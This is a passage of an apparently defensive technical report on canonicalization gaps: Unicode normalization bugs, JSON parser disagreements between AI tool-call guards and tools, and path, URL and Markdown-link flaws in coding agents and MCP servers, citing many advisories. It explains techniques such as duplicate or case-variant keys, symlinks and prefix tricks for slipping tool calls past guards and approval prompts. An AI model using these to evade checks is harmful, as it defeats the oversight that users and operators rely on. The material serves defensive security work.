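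To fix the flaw, Django now compares the addresses a second time in Python, using a method the Unicode Consortium recommends for identifiers, so the result no longer depends only on how the database compares them. It also sends the email to the address stored with the account, not the one entered on the form.

Changing the recipient would have prevented the takeover even without the better comparison. If the lookup wrongly matches an attacker's address to a user's account, the reset link goes to the user, who gets a puzzling email but keeps the account. The better comparison prevents the false match, but relies on the developers having found every way two addresses can wrongly compare as equal.

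Django's developers learned of the problem from a public report about a similar one at GitHub. Because the method was already public, they released the fix immediately, without their usual week of advance notice.

### The same errors in 2026

Programmers have known the remedy for decades, but new cases keep appearing. Caddy, a popular web server, can pass requests to PHP programs. To do so, it must find the extension ".php" in the requested path. Everything up to and including the extension names the program to run, and the rest is data for that program.

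*CVE-2026-27590 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains the cause of Caddy's flaw. Caddy made a lower-case copy of the path, found the extension in the copy, and then cut the original at the same byte position. Some letters take two bytes in upper case and three in lower case, so the position could be wrong for the original. Caddy could then run a different file from the intended one. On a site that accepts uploads, an attacker might get an uploaded file to run as a program. Version 2.11.1 fixed the flaw in February 2026.

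A researcher had first reported the error in FrankenPHP, a PHP server whose developers had adapted the code from Caddy. Caddy's developers then ported FrankenPHP's patch, according to GCVE's *GHSA-5R3V-VC8M-M96G* (2026), a database copy of the advisory. OSV's *CVE-2026-45062* (2026), a record in a database of open-source flaws, lists a second FrankenPHP vulnerability that begins with version 1.11.2, the release that fixed the first. Caddy had the second vulnerability too because its developers had adapted FrankenPHP's code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45135* (2026).

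The replacement code used a general Unicode search whenever a path contained a non-ASCII character. That search treats many decorative letters as equal to plain ones, so it could find the extension ".php" in a file name that didn't contain it. A separate logic error could report a match even when the search had failed. The advisory in GCVE's *CWE-176*, a list of Unicode-handling flaws, traces both errors to the decision to use that search. Caddy's configuration already guaranteed that every extension on its list consisted of lower-case ASCII letters, so a non-ASCII character could never be part of a genuine match, and the correct comparison was simpler than either of the faulty ones. FrankenPHP 1.12.3 and Caddy 2.11.3 contain the fix.

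The year's other clear example doesn't require an attacker. Developers who use setuptools to package Python code for publication can list files to leave out, such as those containing passwords or private settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59890 Detail* (2026), setuptools compared these exclusion rules with file names without normalizing either. On a Mac, a rule for a name with an accented letter could be in NFC while the file's name was in NFD. The file system treats the two spellings as one name, but setuptools found no match and included the file in the package.

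The harm can be permanent, because the public index of Python packages doesn't let anyone alter a package after publication. The developer gets no visual warning, since the two spellings look identical. According to the advisory reproduced by GCVE, setuptools already contained a function for normalizing names, but the code that matched the rules never called it. In a test on a Mac, an exclusion rule worked for a file with a plain ASCII name and failed for one with an accent. The advisory recommends normalizing both the rule and the file name, and excluding too much rather than too little when in doubt. Version 83.0.0 fixed the flaw in July 2026.

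### How common is it?

At Black Hat 2025, a security conference, the two speakers of Barnett and Barnett, in *Lost In Ⲧ𝖗𝛂ռ𝔰𝕝𝚊𝔱Ꭵ𝞼𝘯*, a talk whose title is itself spelled with lookalike letters, compared web traffic to the children's game of telephone. Each system between the visitor and the application may pass on a slightly different message. They place the result under CWE-180, MITRE's category for validating too early, and they sort the errors into five families:

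- decoding errors, in which a program misreads the bytes of a character
- truncation, in which a program keeps only part of a character's number and so turns it into another character
- confusables
- changes of case
- combining marks, including database comparisons that ignore accents

One decoding error involves "overlong" encodings, which pad a character with zeros so that it takes more bytes than it needs. UTF-8 forbids them, but a faulty decoder accepts them. A filter that looks for the normal bytes of a slash misses the overlong version, which the decoder later turns into a slash.

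Barnett and Barnett recommend normalizing before any security logic, validating how each system decodes web addresses, and confirming which normalization forms are in use. Their talk catalogues techniques but doesn't measure how often the errors occur.

Vulnerability databases allow a rough count. *CWE-180* (2006), a running list from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, contained 95 vulnerabilities in mid-November 2026. Its 2006 date is that of MITRE's first draft of the category. A month earlier, GCVE's *CWE-180*, from a related database, contained 74. The two databases may not hold the same records, so the difference is not a monthly rate.

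Even 95 is probably too low, because whoever files a record chooses its category, and many choose one other than CWE-180. The setuptools flaw and Caddy's second flaw are both filed under CWE-176, the category for mishandled Unicode, and not under CWE-180. GCVE's list for CWE-176 had 69 entries. Some entries under CWE-180 are also too vague to judge, including one for NVIDIA firmware that mentions only "improper processing of input data". The lists show that developers still make this mistake, but not whether it is becoming more common.

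### Four lessons

**Code should canonicalize input before checking it.** Two recently fixed flaws came from converting input after the check. Stoatchat, a chat service, validated user names and then converted unusual Unicode letters to plainer ones without validating the result. According to GCVE, names could end up containing forbidden characters or exceeding the 32-character limit. In Eclipse BaSyx, a set of industrial software components, the access check read a path with its final slash, while the component that chose the action removed the slash first. GCVE's *CWE-180* gives this flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, because a request that matched none of the access rules went through unchecked. A check that refused paths matching no rule would have blocked those requests, even though the two components read the path differently.

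Canonicalizing more aggressively isn't always safer. FrankenPHP's replacement code failed because it merged names that the file system keeps separate.

Spotify's final rule adds one extra function call per name. Developers can also test the function for idempotence by running it twice on every Unicode code point and reporting any whose output changes on the second pass. This test would have caught Spotify's flaw if someone had rerun it after the Python upgrade. It can't cover every combination of characters, so checking each name is still worthwhile. Idempotence also doesn't guarantee that two programs agree, because two idempotent functions can produce different canonical forms of the same name.

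The safest arrangement is to parse the input once and give the result to both the check and the component that acts on it. In a 2026 record that CIRCL reproduces, the developers of fast-uri, a library for handling web addresses, advise applications that can't upgrade to check the parsed address type against an allowlist and then use that parsed result instead of the raw text. This is straightforward within one program, but much harder when a website checks the address and a visitor's browser acts on it, as in Birch's OAuth case, because the website can't choose the browser's parser. Rejecting irregular addresses is then the better option, and both Microsoft in 2000 and Python in 2019 chose it.

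**Code should act on the stored record instead of the submitted string.** Once Django has found an account, it can use the trustworthy email address stored there and ignore the one on the form. The same principle would have protected Spotify's users. If the reset link had identified the account by a fixed number from the database, the software would not have converted the name a second time, and the password would have changed on the account whose owner received the email.

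When an input has no stored record, such as the address of a server that a program has never contacted, the program can still act on the exact value it checked. MongoDB's Node.js driver didn't do this until a fix in November 2026. It checked that each server name it received belonged to the expected domain, but then built the connection address from the original text, in which certain characters could end the name early. According to CIRCL, someone able to forge those server names could redirect the connection and obtain passwords and data. Encryption didn't prevent this, because the driver verified the server's certificate against the redirected name.

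## When do a guard and a tool read the same call differently?

The programs that handle a tool call often parse its JSON arguments with different libraries, written in different programming languages. These libraries can produce different results from the same JSON wherever the standard allows more than one behavior.

### What the JSON standard leaves open

A JSON object is a set of names, each with a value. A payment request, for example, might contain the name "amount" with the value 10. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the standard also known as RFC 8259, states that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". In internet standards, a capitalized SHOULD is a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. An object that repeats a name is therefore valid JSON, but Bray calls the behavior of software that receives one "unpredictable". Many parsers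 report only the last value, others stop with an error, and some report every value.

Suppose a policy allows payments of up to 100, and a request gives "amount" twice, first as 10 and then as 500. If the guard's parser keeps the first value and the payment tool's parser keeps the last, the guard approves a payment of 10 but the tool pays 500. This canonicalization gap exists even though both parsers conform to the standard.

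People working on JSON knew repeated names were a problem years before the current standard. In the blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013), Bray wrote that he had just learned repeated names were legal and asked readers not to use them. Of JSON's three definitions at the time, one didn't mention repeated names, another advised against them, and the third, the JavaScript standard, made later values overwrite earlier ones. In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) wrote that in a perfect world the SHOULD in the advice against repeated names would become a MUST, "but we can't". He proposed requiring parsers to either reject repeated names or keep only the last value. The 2017 standard describes what parsers do with repeated names but doesn't adopt that rule.

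In October 2025 a reader reported the recommendation as an error because ECMA-404, JSON's other official specification, doesn't restrict names in this way. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025), an editor rejected the report the next day. The 2017 standard already acknowledges that it advises against some practices that ECMA-404 allows.

In 2017, the ambiguity let users of CouchDB, a database, make themselves administrators. CouchDB's JavaScript parser could find an empty list of roles in the same user description where its Erlang parser found the administrator role, according to a comment on a proposal by dsnet, a developer of the programming language Go.

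Parsers can also read the same number differently. The standard lets a parser limit the range and precision of the numbers it accepts, and many parsers store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format. The standard guarantees exact agreement only for integers from −(2⁵³ − 1) to 2⁵³ − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. The floating-point format can't represent 9,007,199,254,740,993, so these parsers round it to 9,007,199,254,740,992. If the number is an account ID, a guard that keeps exact integers and a tool that rounds them will refer to different accounts.

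JSON also lets a writer replace any character in a string with an escape, which is a backslash followed by a code for the character's number. A parser turns escapes back into characters, so the escaped and plain spellings of a word become equal, but a filter that searches the raw text treats them as different. Bray warns that programs can make this mistake when they compare names without converting escapes.

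A JSON parser must accept everything that fits the JSON grammar, but it may accept other forms too. For example, the grammar excludes NaN ("not a number"), but Python's standard parser accepts it by default.

### What common parsers do

Go's *Package json* illustrates the danger with two services, one that authenticates a request and one that executes it. If they attribute the request to different users, an attacker can log in as one user and act as another. The documentation of Go's original JSON package also warns about systems that use several independent parsers.

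Go now has two JSON packages, and their default settings differ on several of these choices:

| Input | Go's original package | Go's newer package | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated name | Later value replaces the earlier one or merges with it | Rejects the input | JavaScript keeps the last value |
| A name in different letter case | Treats it as the same name | Treats it as a different name | Usually treats it as a different name |
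| A name the program doesn't expect | Ignores it | Ignores it | Some parsers keep it |
| Text that isn't valid UTF-8 | Replaces the invalid bytes | Rejects the input | Varies |

Many parsers, but not all, keep the last value when a JSON object repeats a key. Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that the MySQL database kept the first value and discarded the rest.

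Field names that differ only in letter case can act as duplicates even though they aren't exact repeats. Go's original JSON package treats "amount" and "Amount" as the same field, and when a call contains both, it uses the later one. Most other parsers treat them as two separate names. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists this among the package's surprising behaviors. It marks the acceptance of unknown names as "mitigable", but not the case-insensitive matching.

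In 2023 dsnet wrote that the newer package would reject repeated names by default because they are a security risk. That package joined Go's standard library in August 2026, according to the version 1.27 release notes (Go, 2026). But the original package keeps its old behavior, and switching is optional. Guards and tool servers that use the original will keep matching names loosely unless their developers change them.

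Some differences come from the tool's schema rather than the JSON text. A schema can define a default value for an optional field, and when a call omits that field, some components fill in the default and others don't. A guard may then approve a call without checking a value that the tool receives.

Schemas also accept fields they don't declare, unless the schema's author forbids them. One component may drop an undeclared field while another passes it on. If a guard checks only the declared fields and a gateway behind it forwards everything, the tool can receive an unchecked value. Whether a schema is itself valid can also depend on the version of JSON Schema, the language developers use to write schemas. For example, an older way of describing list items is valid in one version but invalid in a later one.

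### A fix with a new quirk

The MCP Go SDK is a library for building MCP clients and servers in Go. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for requesting function calls in JSON with exact, case-sensitive field names. The SDK parsed these messages with Go's original JSON package, so it also accepted names in the wrong case.

According to the February 2026 advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), the package also treated two non-ASCII characters, the long s and the Kelvin sign, as the ordinary letters s and k. Unicode case folding does the same, but JSON-RPC does not call for any folding.

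The MCP SDKs for TypeScript and Python match names exactly and would reject the same messages, according to GCVE's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026). If a guard and a server use different SDKs, one could therefore accept a message that the other rejects. NIST's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* lists versions before 1.3.1 as affected. The developers fixed the flaw in that version by switching to the case-sensitive decoder in segmentio/encoding.

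The new decoder instead ignored null characters (control codes with the number zero) at the end of a name, so it treated a name followed by one as the plain name. If a message contained both versions of the name, the decoder used the last one. According to Docker's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj*, a proxy or policy layer that looked for exact names might not detect such a message. OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026) dates this advisory to March 19, three weeks after the first, and rates the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10.

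Version 1.4.1 of the SDK contains the fix, according to Go's vulnerability database (2026). Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz later tested the decoder library before and after its own correction. The corrected version treats the two names as different, as Go's original package, which the SDK had abandoned, already did.

### A gateway that rewrote the message

The SDK's loose matching also affected Envoy AI Gateway, a program that routes requests from agents to tool servers. GCVE's *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026) describes how the gateway could undo a check that another component had already made:

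1. A policy proxy in front of the gateway read the tool's name from the correctly spelled field. The policy permitted that tool, so the proxy passed the message on.
2. The gateway ignored letter case when it parsed the message. If the message also contained the field in a different case, the later value replaced the approved one.
3. The gateway wrote the message out again with the standard field name and the replaced value.
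4. The tool server received a well-formed message that named only one tool, and ran that tool.

The proxy and the tool server could both match names exactly and still end up with different calls, because the gateway changed the message between them. A test that sent both the same bytes would have missed the flaw. In effect, the gateway canonicalized the message after the check, the order CWE-180 warns against.

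The same flaw affected requests for prompts and stored resources. The advisory recommends matching names exactly, rejecting unknown fields in the parts of the message that the protocol reserves, and having gateways rewrite messages only when necessary. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) lists version 0.6.0 as the fix and gives a severity of only 3.7 out of 10, because it rates the attack as difficult and the damage as limited. That score may be too low for an organization that relies on the proxy to keep users away from certain tools, since the advisory warns that the flaw makes the authorization layer ineffective in that case.

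### How many parsers disagree?

In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested the wider set of software that handles tool calls. Their 17 configurations included 12 parsers and five validators, which check arguments against a schema. They gave the parsers identical bytes for one tool with three arguments: an action, a path and a count. A separate program compared the resulting calls. It recorded a disagreement when two parsers accepted an input but returned different calls, and a split when only one accepted it.

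The researchers generated 22 artificial inputs with repeated or disguised names. Seven repeated a name exactly, four added a null character to a name and 11 changed its letter case. The researchers compared 11 parsers in pairs, and 43 of the 55 pairs returned different values for at least one of these inputs. They left out the twelfth parser because they had configured it specially to isolate one behavior.

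The results follow from a few design choices:

- Thirty of the 43 pairs combine a parser that returns every name it finds with one that fills in a fixed list of fields.
- Six pair a Go decoder, which ignores case, with an official MCP SDK, which doesn't.
- Five involve a Python parser set to keep the first value.
- Two come from the null-character quirk.

The programming language matters less than these choices. Two Go decoders disagreed about null characters, while two official MCP SDKs agreed on all 22 inputs.

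No pair of parsers disagreed on the ordinary inputs used as controls. The figure of 43 counts the pairs that a carefully made input can cause to disagree, so it doesn't measure how often normal calls go wrong. It also doesn't count real deployments, because the study paired every parser with every other, including three configurations of the same Python module.

The two official SDKs did much worse on number types. They disagreed on 21 of the 22 inputs that at least one of them accepted. Twenty were integers too large for 64 bits, and the other was a number in quotation marks. One SDK accepted the large integers and converted the quoted number to an integer, while the other rejected both, so the 21 disagreements reflect only two differences in design.

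A rejection usually only blocks a request. It becomes a security problem when the guard and the executor handle the value differently. For example, a guard that enforces a limit might receive text where the executor receives a number.

All the parsers agreed on three inputs with escapes, because every JSON parser decodes escapes the same way. A guard would read these inputs differently from the tool only if it searched the raw text instead of parsing it.

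The survey of schemas covered 5,778 tool declarations from the 100 most-used servers in the Smithery registry and six official reference servers. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at its top level, and 99.8% didn't name a JSON Schema version. Among the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) produced different arguments or verdicts depending on which component processed them.

Default values explain the difference in 541 of these 558 schemas. For the other 17, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. In the 541, the executor received different arguments depending on whether a component filled in the defaults. This can happen without an attacker, because models often leave out optional fields. The difference may be harmless if the default sets the length of a results page, but not if it lets a tool overwrite existing files and the guard never sees it. The study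 filled in the defaults with its own test component, so the 541 are schemas for which a difference could arise, not observed failures.

Parsers can also disagree about where a call ends. Model providers often send a call in pieces, and the connection may break before the last one arrives. In one test, an input was cut off in the middle of the number 12, and one framework's parser for incomplete JSON returned 1, a value the sender never intended. When a response contains several calls, an approval can also attach to the wrong call if the guard approves calls by position and the executor finds them by ID. This can happen even when both parse every argument identically.

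In end-to-end demonstrations, the researchers used several disagreements between guard and tool to trigger actions the guard had not approved. They have sent nine private reports to eight projects and are withholding the names of affected components while those reports remain open. In three of the reported products, the check and the action that follows it treat letter case differently.

### Why logs and approval prompts can mislead

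The current Model Context Protocol specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The November 2025 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call and logging tool use for audits. How well human review and logs catch bad calls depends on which reading of the call the software displays or records.

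The Envoy advisory includes logs from a test in which the policy proxy recorded that a harmless greeting tool had passed the policy check. Less than a tenth of a second later, the tool server recorded a restricted tool running. A reviewer who looked only at the proxy's decisions would conclude that the policy had worked.

An earlier line in the proxy's log recorded the full parameters of the request, including the extra field in a different letter case. To recognize the problem, a reviewer would have had to notice that field and know how the gateway would interpret it. A log that kept only the parsed tool name would have omitted the field.

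Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz suggest recording what the executor receives alongside what the guard approved. A mismatch would reveal the problem, but only after the call had run.

Approval prompts have a similar weakness. If the software parses a call before displaying it, a repeated field name may appear with only one of its values. A prompt built from the approved schema leaves out any fields the schema doesn't declare, including any that would send the user's data to someone else.

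Showing people the raw text is unreliable because they can easily overlook a repeated name or an escaped letter. Even someone who notices that a payment request contains two amounts can't tell from the text which one the tool will pay.

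## Why do rules about files and web addresses fail?

A guard and a tool can parse a call's arguments identically and still end up with different things if one argument is a name that another program has to look up, such as a file path or web address. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around an agent's model, describes the difficulties of permission checks as "less about rules than about reading".

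### From a path to a file

Suppose a coding agent may edit a project freely but must ask before it changes the project's settings. The model proposes an edit to a path, which is a series of folder names ending in a file name. The guard compares this path with its list of protected names. If it finds no match, the tool passes the path to the operating system, which resolves it by looking up one name at a time, starting from the top of the drive or the agent's current folder, until it reaches a file.

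The guard has checked a piece of text, but the edit changes whatever file the lookup reaches. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many exploits against coding agents to this difference between a name and the object it leads to. An operating system can connect many names to one file:

- Windows and macOS normally ignore letter case, as in the "payroll" example.
- Relative segments mean "this folder" or "the folder above". They can change the text of a path without changing where it leads.
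- A symbolic link is an entry that contains another path. The system follows it automatically, so a name inside the project can lead to a file outside it.
- A hard link gives one file a second name, possibly in another folder.
- NTFS, the usual Windows file system, can store a short alternative name for a file. It also has a special syntax for the separate streams of data that one file can contain.

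Operating systems provide functions that resolve a path to its canonical form, and a guard that compares canonical paths avoids most of these problems. Hard links are still a problem because they give the same file multiple names, none of which is canonical. Commey's prototype therefore checks how many names a file has and asks for approval before reading a file with more than one.

A path rule can also fail because of where the agent enforces it. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), three coding agents enforce path rules in three places: the code of the file tool, a sandbox run by the operating system, and an approval prompt. Each covers only some of the agent's tools, so a rule that works for the file editor may not apply when the same agent uses a shell.

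### Cursor's protected files

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can edit files and run commands. A few configuration files determine which programs it starts, including its MCP servers. Anyone who can change those files can run code on the user's computer, so Cursor asks the user to confirm the agent's changes to them.

In 2025 this protection compared file names exactly, including capitalization. According to Lakera, the security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported the flaw, Cursor treated a protected name with different capitalization as a new file and skipped the confirmation. Windows and macOS treated it as the existing file, so the agent could overwrite the configuration that Cursor would later load. Certain relative path segments had the same effect.

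MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2025-59944), lists versions up to 1.6.23 as affected. It rates the severity 8.1 out of 10, assuming that the attack is difficult and needs some action by the user. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) rates it 9.8. The attacker first needs a successful prompt injection, since the agent has to propose the harmful edit. That is a real obstacle but not a large one when the target is a coding agent, which routinely reads repositories and web pages written by strangers.

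Cursor 1.7 normalizes paths and ignores letter case when it compares them. The company's command-line agent had a similar flaw in how it protected its own settings, which Mondoo's *CVE-2025-61593* rates at 7.1. Cursor's policy of having a person confirm changes to these files was already right, but the guard failed to recognise the files. Recognising them would not have required judging the agent's intent, although Lakera concludes that guardrails should consider intent and not just syntax.

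CVE-2025-64108 followed a month later and affected versions up to 1.7.44, including some that already had the first repair. According to the copy of Cursor's advisory in *Sensitive File Modification*, NTFS short names and data-stream syntax could prevent Cursor from detecting protected files. The agent could then overwrite one without asking. MITRE's *Cursor's Sensitive File Modification can Lead to NTFS Path Quirks* (2025) gives a severity of 8.8, higher than MITRE's score for the first flaw because it rates the attack as easy and assumes no user action. An attacker again needs a prompt injection, or else a malicious model, and the flaw affects only systems that support NTFS. Cursor 2.0 normalizes paths by NTFS rules before the guard checks them.

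A third flaw from the same period arose because Windows accepts two kinds of slash between folder names. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64107* reports that Cursor detected suspicious relative path segments written with one kind of slash but missed those written with the other.

Cursor's list of protected files is a denylist, so any protected path it fails to match remains accessible. A guard that imitates the file system must handle all the different ways to write a path to the same file, on every operating system where the product runs. Cursor's developers had to add these one advisory at a time. It is safer to have the operating system resolve the path, because the same system will later open the file.

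### Files that don't exist yet

Agents often create files, and an operating system can't fully resolve a path to a file that doesn't exist yet. Commey found this problem in the prototype built to prevent canonicalization gaps. On macOS, the function that resolved paths returned existing folder names with the capitalization stored on disk, but left any new part of the path as it was written in the request. A case-sensitive rule could therefore miss a protected file when it was created. The prototype now ignores case in all its path rules.

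Cursor had a more serious flaw of this kind in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* explains that before a write, the agent canonicalized the target path to check that it was inside the workspace, the folder the agent may change. If canonicalization failed, the agent used the original path and wrote without approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a missing target as one possible cause of failure. After such a failure, a symbolic link inside the workspace could direct the write anywhere the user had permission to write. OpenCVE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) rates the severity at 9.3 and lists version 3.0 as the fix.

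Unlike the guards involved in the 2025 flaws, this one did canonicalize first. But it failed open, continuing after an error. A guard that can't determine where a path leads should refuse the write or ask the user.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, had a related flaw. Its check could accept a link to a file outside the workspace if that file did not exist yet, so the first write through the link created the file outside the workspace. According to OSV's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5*, version 2026.2.26 fixes this by working out where the missing file would be and checking that location. The new check still allows links that stay inside the workspace, which many projects need.

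Some alternative names come from the agent's own software. In a separate OpenClaw flaw, the guard validated paths with a certain leading character before canonicalizing them, while the code that opened files handled that character differently. The flaw mattered only with certain non-default settings, according to GCVE's *GHSA-27CR-4P5M-74RJ* (2026). VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.24* rates its severity at 6. The operating system's resolving function wouldn't have helped the guard on its own, because the guard and the file-opening code interpreted the path differently before it reached the operating system.

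Links can also mislead people. *GhostApproval*, published by Wiz in July 2026, reported that approval prompts in several coding assistants showed a link's name instead of the file outside the project that the edit would change. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Anthropic at first replied that the case lay outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz objected that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument about the prompt, since trusting a project isn't the same as agreeing to changes elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code now resolves links and warns users before it writes to sensitive files. Anthropic says it added the warning nine days before it received the report.

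Wiz recommends resolving links before showing a prompt, warning explicitly if the target is outside the workspace, and writing nothing until the user agrees.

### Why a shared beginning proves nothing

A rule that permits one folder is an allowlist, so it fails when the guard wrongly matches a path outside that folder. Programmers often cause this by testing whether the path's text begins with the permitted folder's text.

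Suppose the agent may use only "/team/plan". The path "/team/plan/budget" begins with that text and lies inside the folder. But "/team/planning/budget" begins with the same characters, although "planning" is a different folder. A correct test compares whole names. Write the canonical path as a sequence of names p₁, …, pₘ and the permitted folder as d₁, …, dₙ. The path lies in the folder, or is the folder itself, only if

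m ≥ n and pᵢ = dᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

In the example, d₂ is "plan" and p₂ is "planning", so the test correctly fails. Both paths must be canonical before the test, because otherwise a relative segment or link later in the path could still lead out of the folder.

Anthropic's Filesystem server, a reference MCP server for working with local files, allowed any path that began with the name of an approved folder, according to Cymulate, the security company that discovered the flaw. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) covers this flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers a second one, in which the same server followed symbolic links out of approved folders.

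A month after those two advisories, Anthropic published one for the same prefix error in Claude Code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker must find or create a folder whose name begins with the working folder's name, and must also get untrusted content into the model's context. In April 2026, VulDB's *Submit #803495* (2026) reported the same error in an unrelated MCP file server. That server used one faulty function to check reads, writes, moves and deletions, so the error affected all four.

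A prefix test checks the wrong end of a web address's host name, because host names go from specific to general, the reverse of folder paths. The owner of "example.org" controls "docs.example.org" because that name ends in "example.org", but a longer name that only begins with "example.org" can belong to whoever registered its ending. A guard should therefore compare host names one whole dot-separated part at a time, starting from the right.

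Claude Code could fetch pages from a list of trusted domains without asking, and it used a prefix test to recognise them, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*. This allowed automatic requests to domains that an attacker controlled, according to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026). The web crawler in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, was supposed to stay on one site. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-26019*, it compared the beginnings of addresses and so could follow links to other sites. It also didn't exclude private network addresses, so a hostile page could direct it to a company's internal systems. OSV's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) rates this flaw as much less severe than the others.

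| Software | What the prefix test compared | Fixed in | Severity | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Filesystem server | File path and permitted folder | 2025.7.1 | 7.3 | OSV |
| Claude Code | File path and working folder | 0.2.111 | 7.7 | INCIBE |
| Claude Code | Requested address and trusted domain | 1.0.111 | 7.1 | OSV |
| LangChain crawler | Link and starting address | 1.1.14 | 4.1 | OSV |

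The first three scores use version 4 of the severity scale and the last uses version 3, so they aren't strictly comparable. On version 3, Claude Code's folder flaw scores 9.1.

A guard can also mistake another part of a web address for the host, even if it compares host names correctly. Web addresses may include a user name before the host, and Browser Use, a library that lets agents operate a browser, mishandled this when it checked its list of allowed domains. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) rates the flaw at 4.0 and lists version 0.1.45 as the fix. The address stayed the same between the check and the request, unlike the host names in the cases Birch described.

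Even a correct check covers only the address in the request. The server may answer with a redirect, an instruction to go to another address. Commey's prototype therefore checks every redirect against the same rules. It also checks the port, the number that identifies a service on a host, because permission to use one service shouldn't grant access to the others.

### Missing checks and faulty ones

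A survey of MCP servers suggests that faulty path checks are widespread, not limited to the cases in the advisories. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search source code for unsafe handling of paths. The model flagged 2,818 of the 4,292 servers for which the analysis returned results. Of its 10,304 findings, 61.6% were checks that an attacker might get around, such as prefix tests, and 36.4% were missing checks.

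These findings are warnings, and some involve addresses that can't expose local files. To confirm flaws, the researchers placed fake credentials outside the folders each tool should need and tested whether a call could reach them. They confirmed 150 cases, mostly by finding the fake credentials in the tool's response. Faulty checks account for most of the warnings, but only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases involved getting around an explicit check in the source code. Better canonicalization would not help a server that never checks paths.

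Python servers more often lacked a path check, while Node (JavaScript) servers more often had a faulty one. Huang and colleagues attribute the Node result partly to MCP's TypeScript SDK, which has no function for testing whether a path lies in a folder. They recommend adding one so that developers don't have to write their own prefix tests.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities disclosed through February 2026. Five of them allowed access to paths outside the permitted folder. One of those five was in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server was supposed to stay within one repository, but before version 2025.12.17 it didn't properly check that requested paths were inside that repository.

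That Git server could also add files from outside the repository because it passed their paths to a library that did not check them. According to Huang and colleagues, a later repair in version 2026.1.14 goes further by adding files through Git's own command-line program, which rejects such paths. The program that reads the file now also enforces the limit, so enforcement doesn't depend on the server and another component interpreting the path the same way.

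### Links in a model's reply

A model's reply can cause a web request without any tool call. Chat applications commonly display replies written in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. A renderer turns the Markdown into headings, links and images. A browser usually fetches an image as soon as it appears, and a link's address can carry data to the server it names. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an attacker can use prompt injection to put private text from a conversation into such an address.

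An application can filter links before it displays a model's reply, which makes the filter the guard and the renderer and browser the executor. Markdown has several ways to write a link, and renderers support different extensions. If the filter searches the text for one form and the renderer recognises another, a working link stays in the reply. It's safer to have the renderer parse the reply first, then check the host of every link and image it finds before the browser fetches anything.

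Asking the user to inspect links is a weak substitute. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents, in which a clickable link contained private data in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024.

In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attacker's email could make the same assistant retrieve internal data and send it in a request the attacker could observe, without any action by the user. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3, and NVD rated it 7.5.

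Amazon used a simpler remedy for a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q: it stopped rendering links. Users lose clickable links, but Amazon does not need a filter that recognises every way of writing one.

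## Why can a text filter not tell what a shell command will do?

A shell command is a short program, whereas a file path or a web address names one thing. A shell reads commands as text and starts other programs to carry them out. Coding agents use shells constantly because they can search files, run tests and install software through a single tool. A guard that checks a command's text has to predict what the shell will do with it, including how the shell will rewrite the text before running anything.

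### From text to running program

Bash is the usual shell on Linux. GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, a page of its manual, describes roughly these steps:

1. Bash splits the text into words and operators, following rules about quotation marks.
2. It groups the words into commands. One piece of text can contain several.
3. It expands the words. For example, it replaces a variable with its value, a pattern with the names of matching files, and an embedded command with that command's output.
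4. It sets up redirections, which connect a command's input or output to a file, and removes them from the list of arguments.
5. It runs the resulting commands.

Expansion causes most of the difficulty for a guard. Suppose a variable holds the text "annual report". If a command uses the variable without quotation marks, Bash splits the value at the space, and the program receives two names, "annual" and "report". If the variable is inside double quotation marks, the program receives one name. Bash also replaces a pattern that matches all text files with the names of the text files in the folder at that moment. According to GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, Bash removes the quotation marks last, so the program never receives them.

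The definition of a canonicalization gap used e(x) for the executor's reading of an input x. A shell's reading also depends on the state of the computer, including its variables, files and settings, so it is e(x, σ), where σ is that state. For example, the same string can delete one file today and forty tomorrow. A guard that has only x can't compute e(x, σ), so converting the text to a canonical form won't close the gap.

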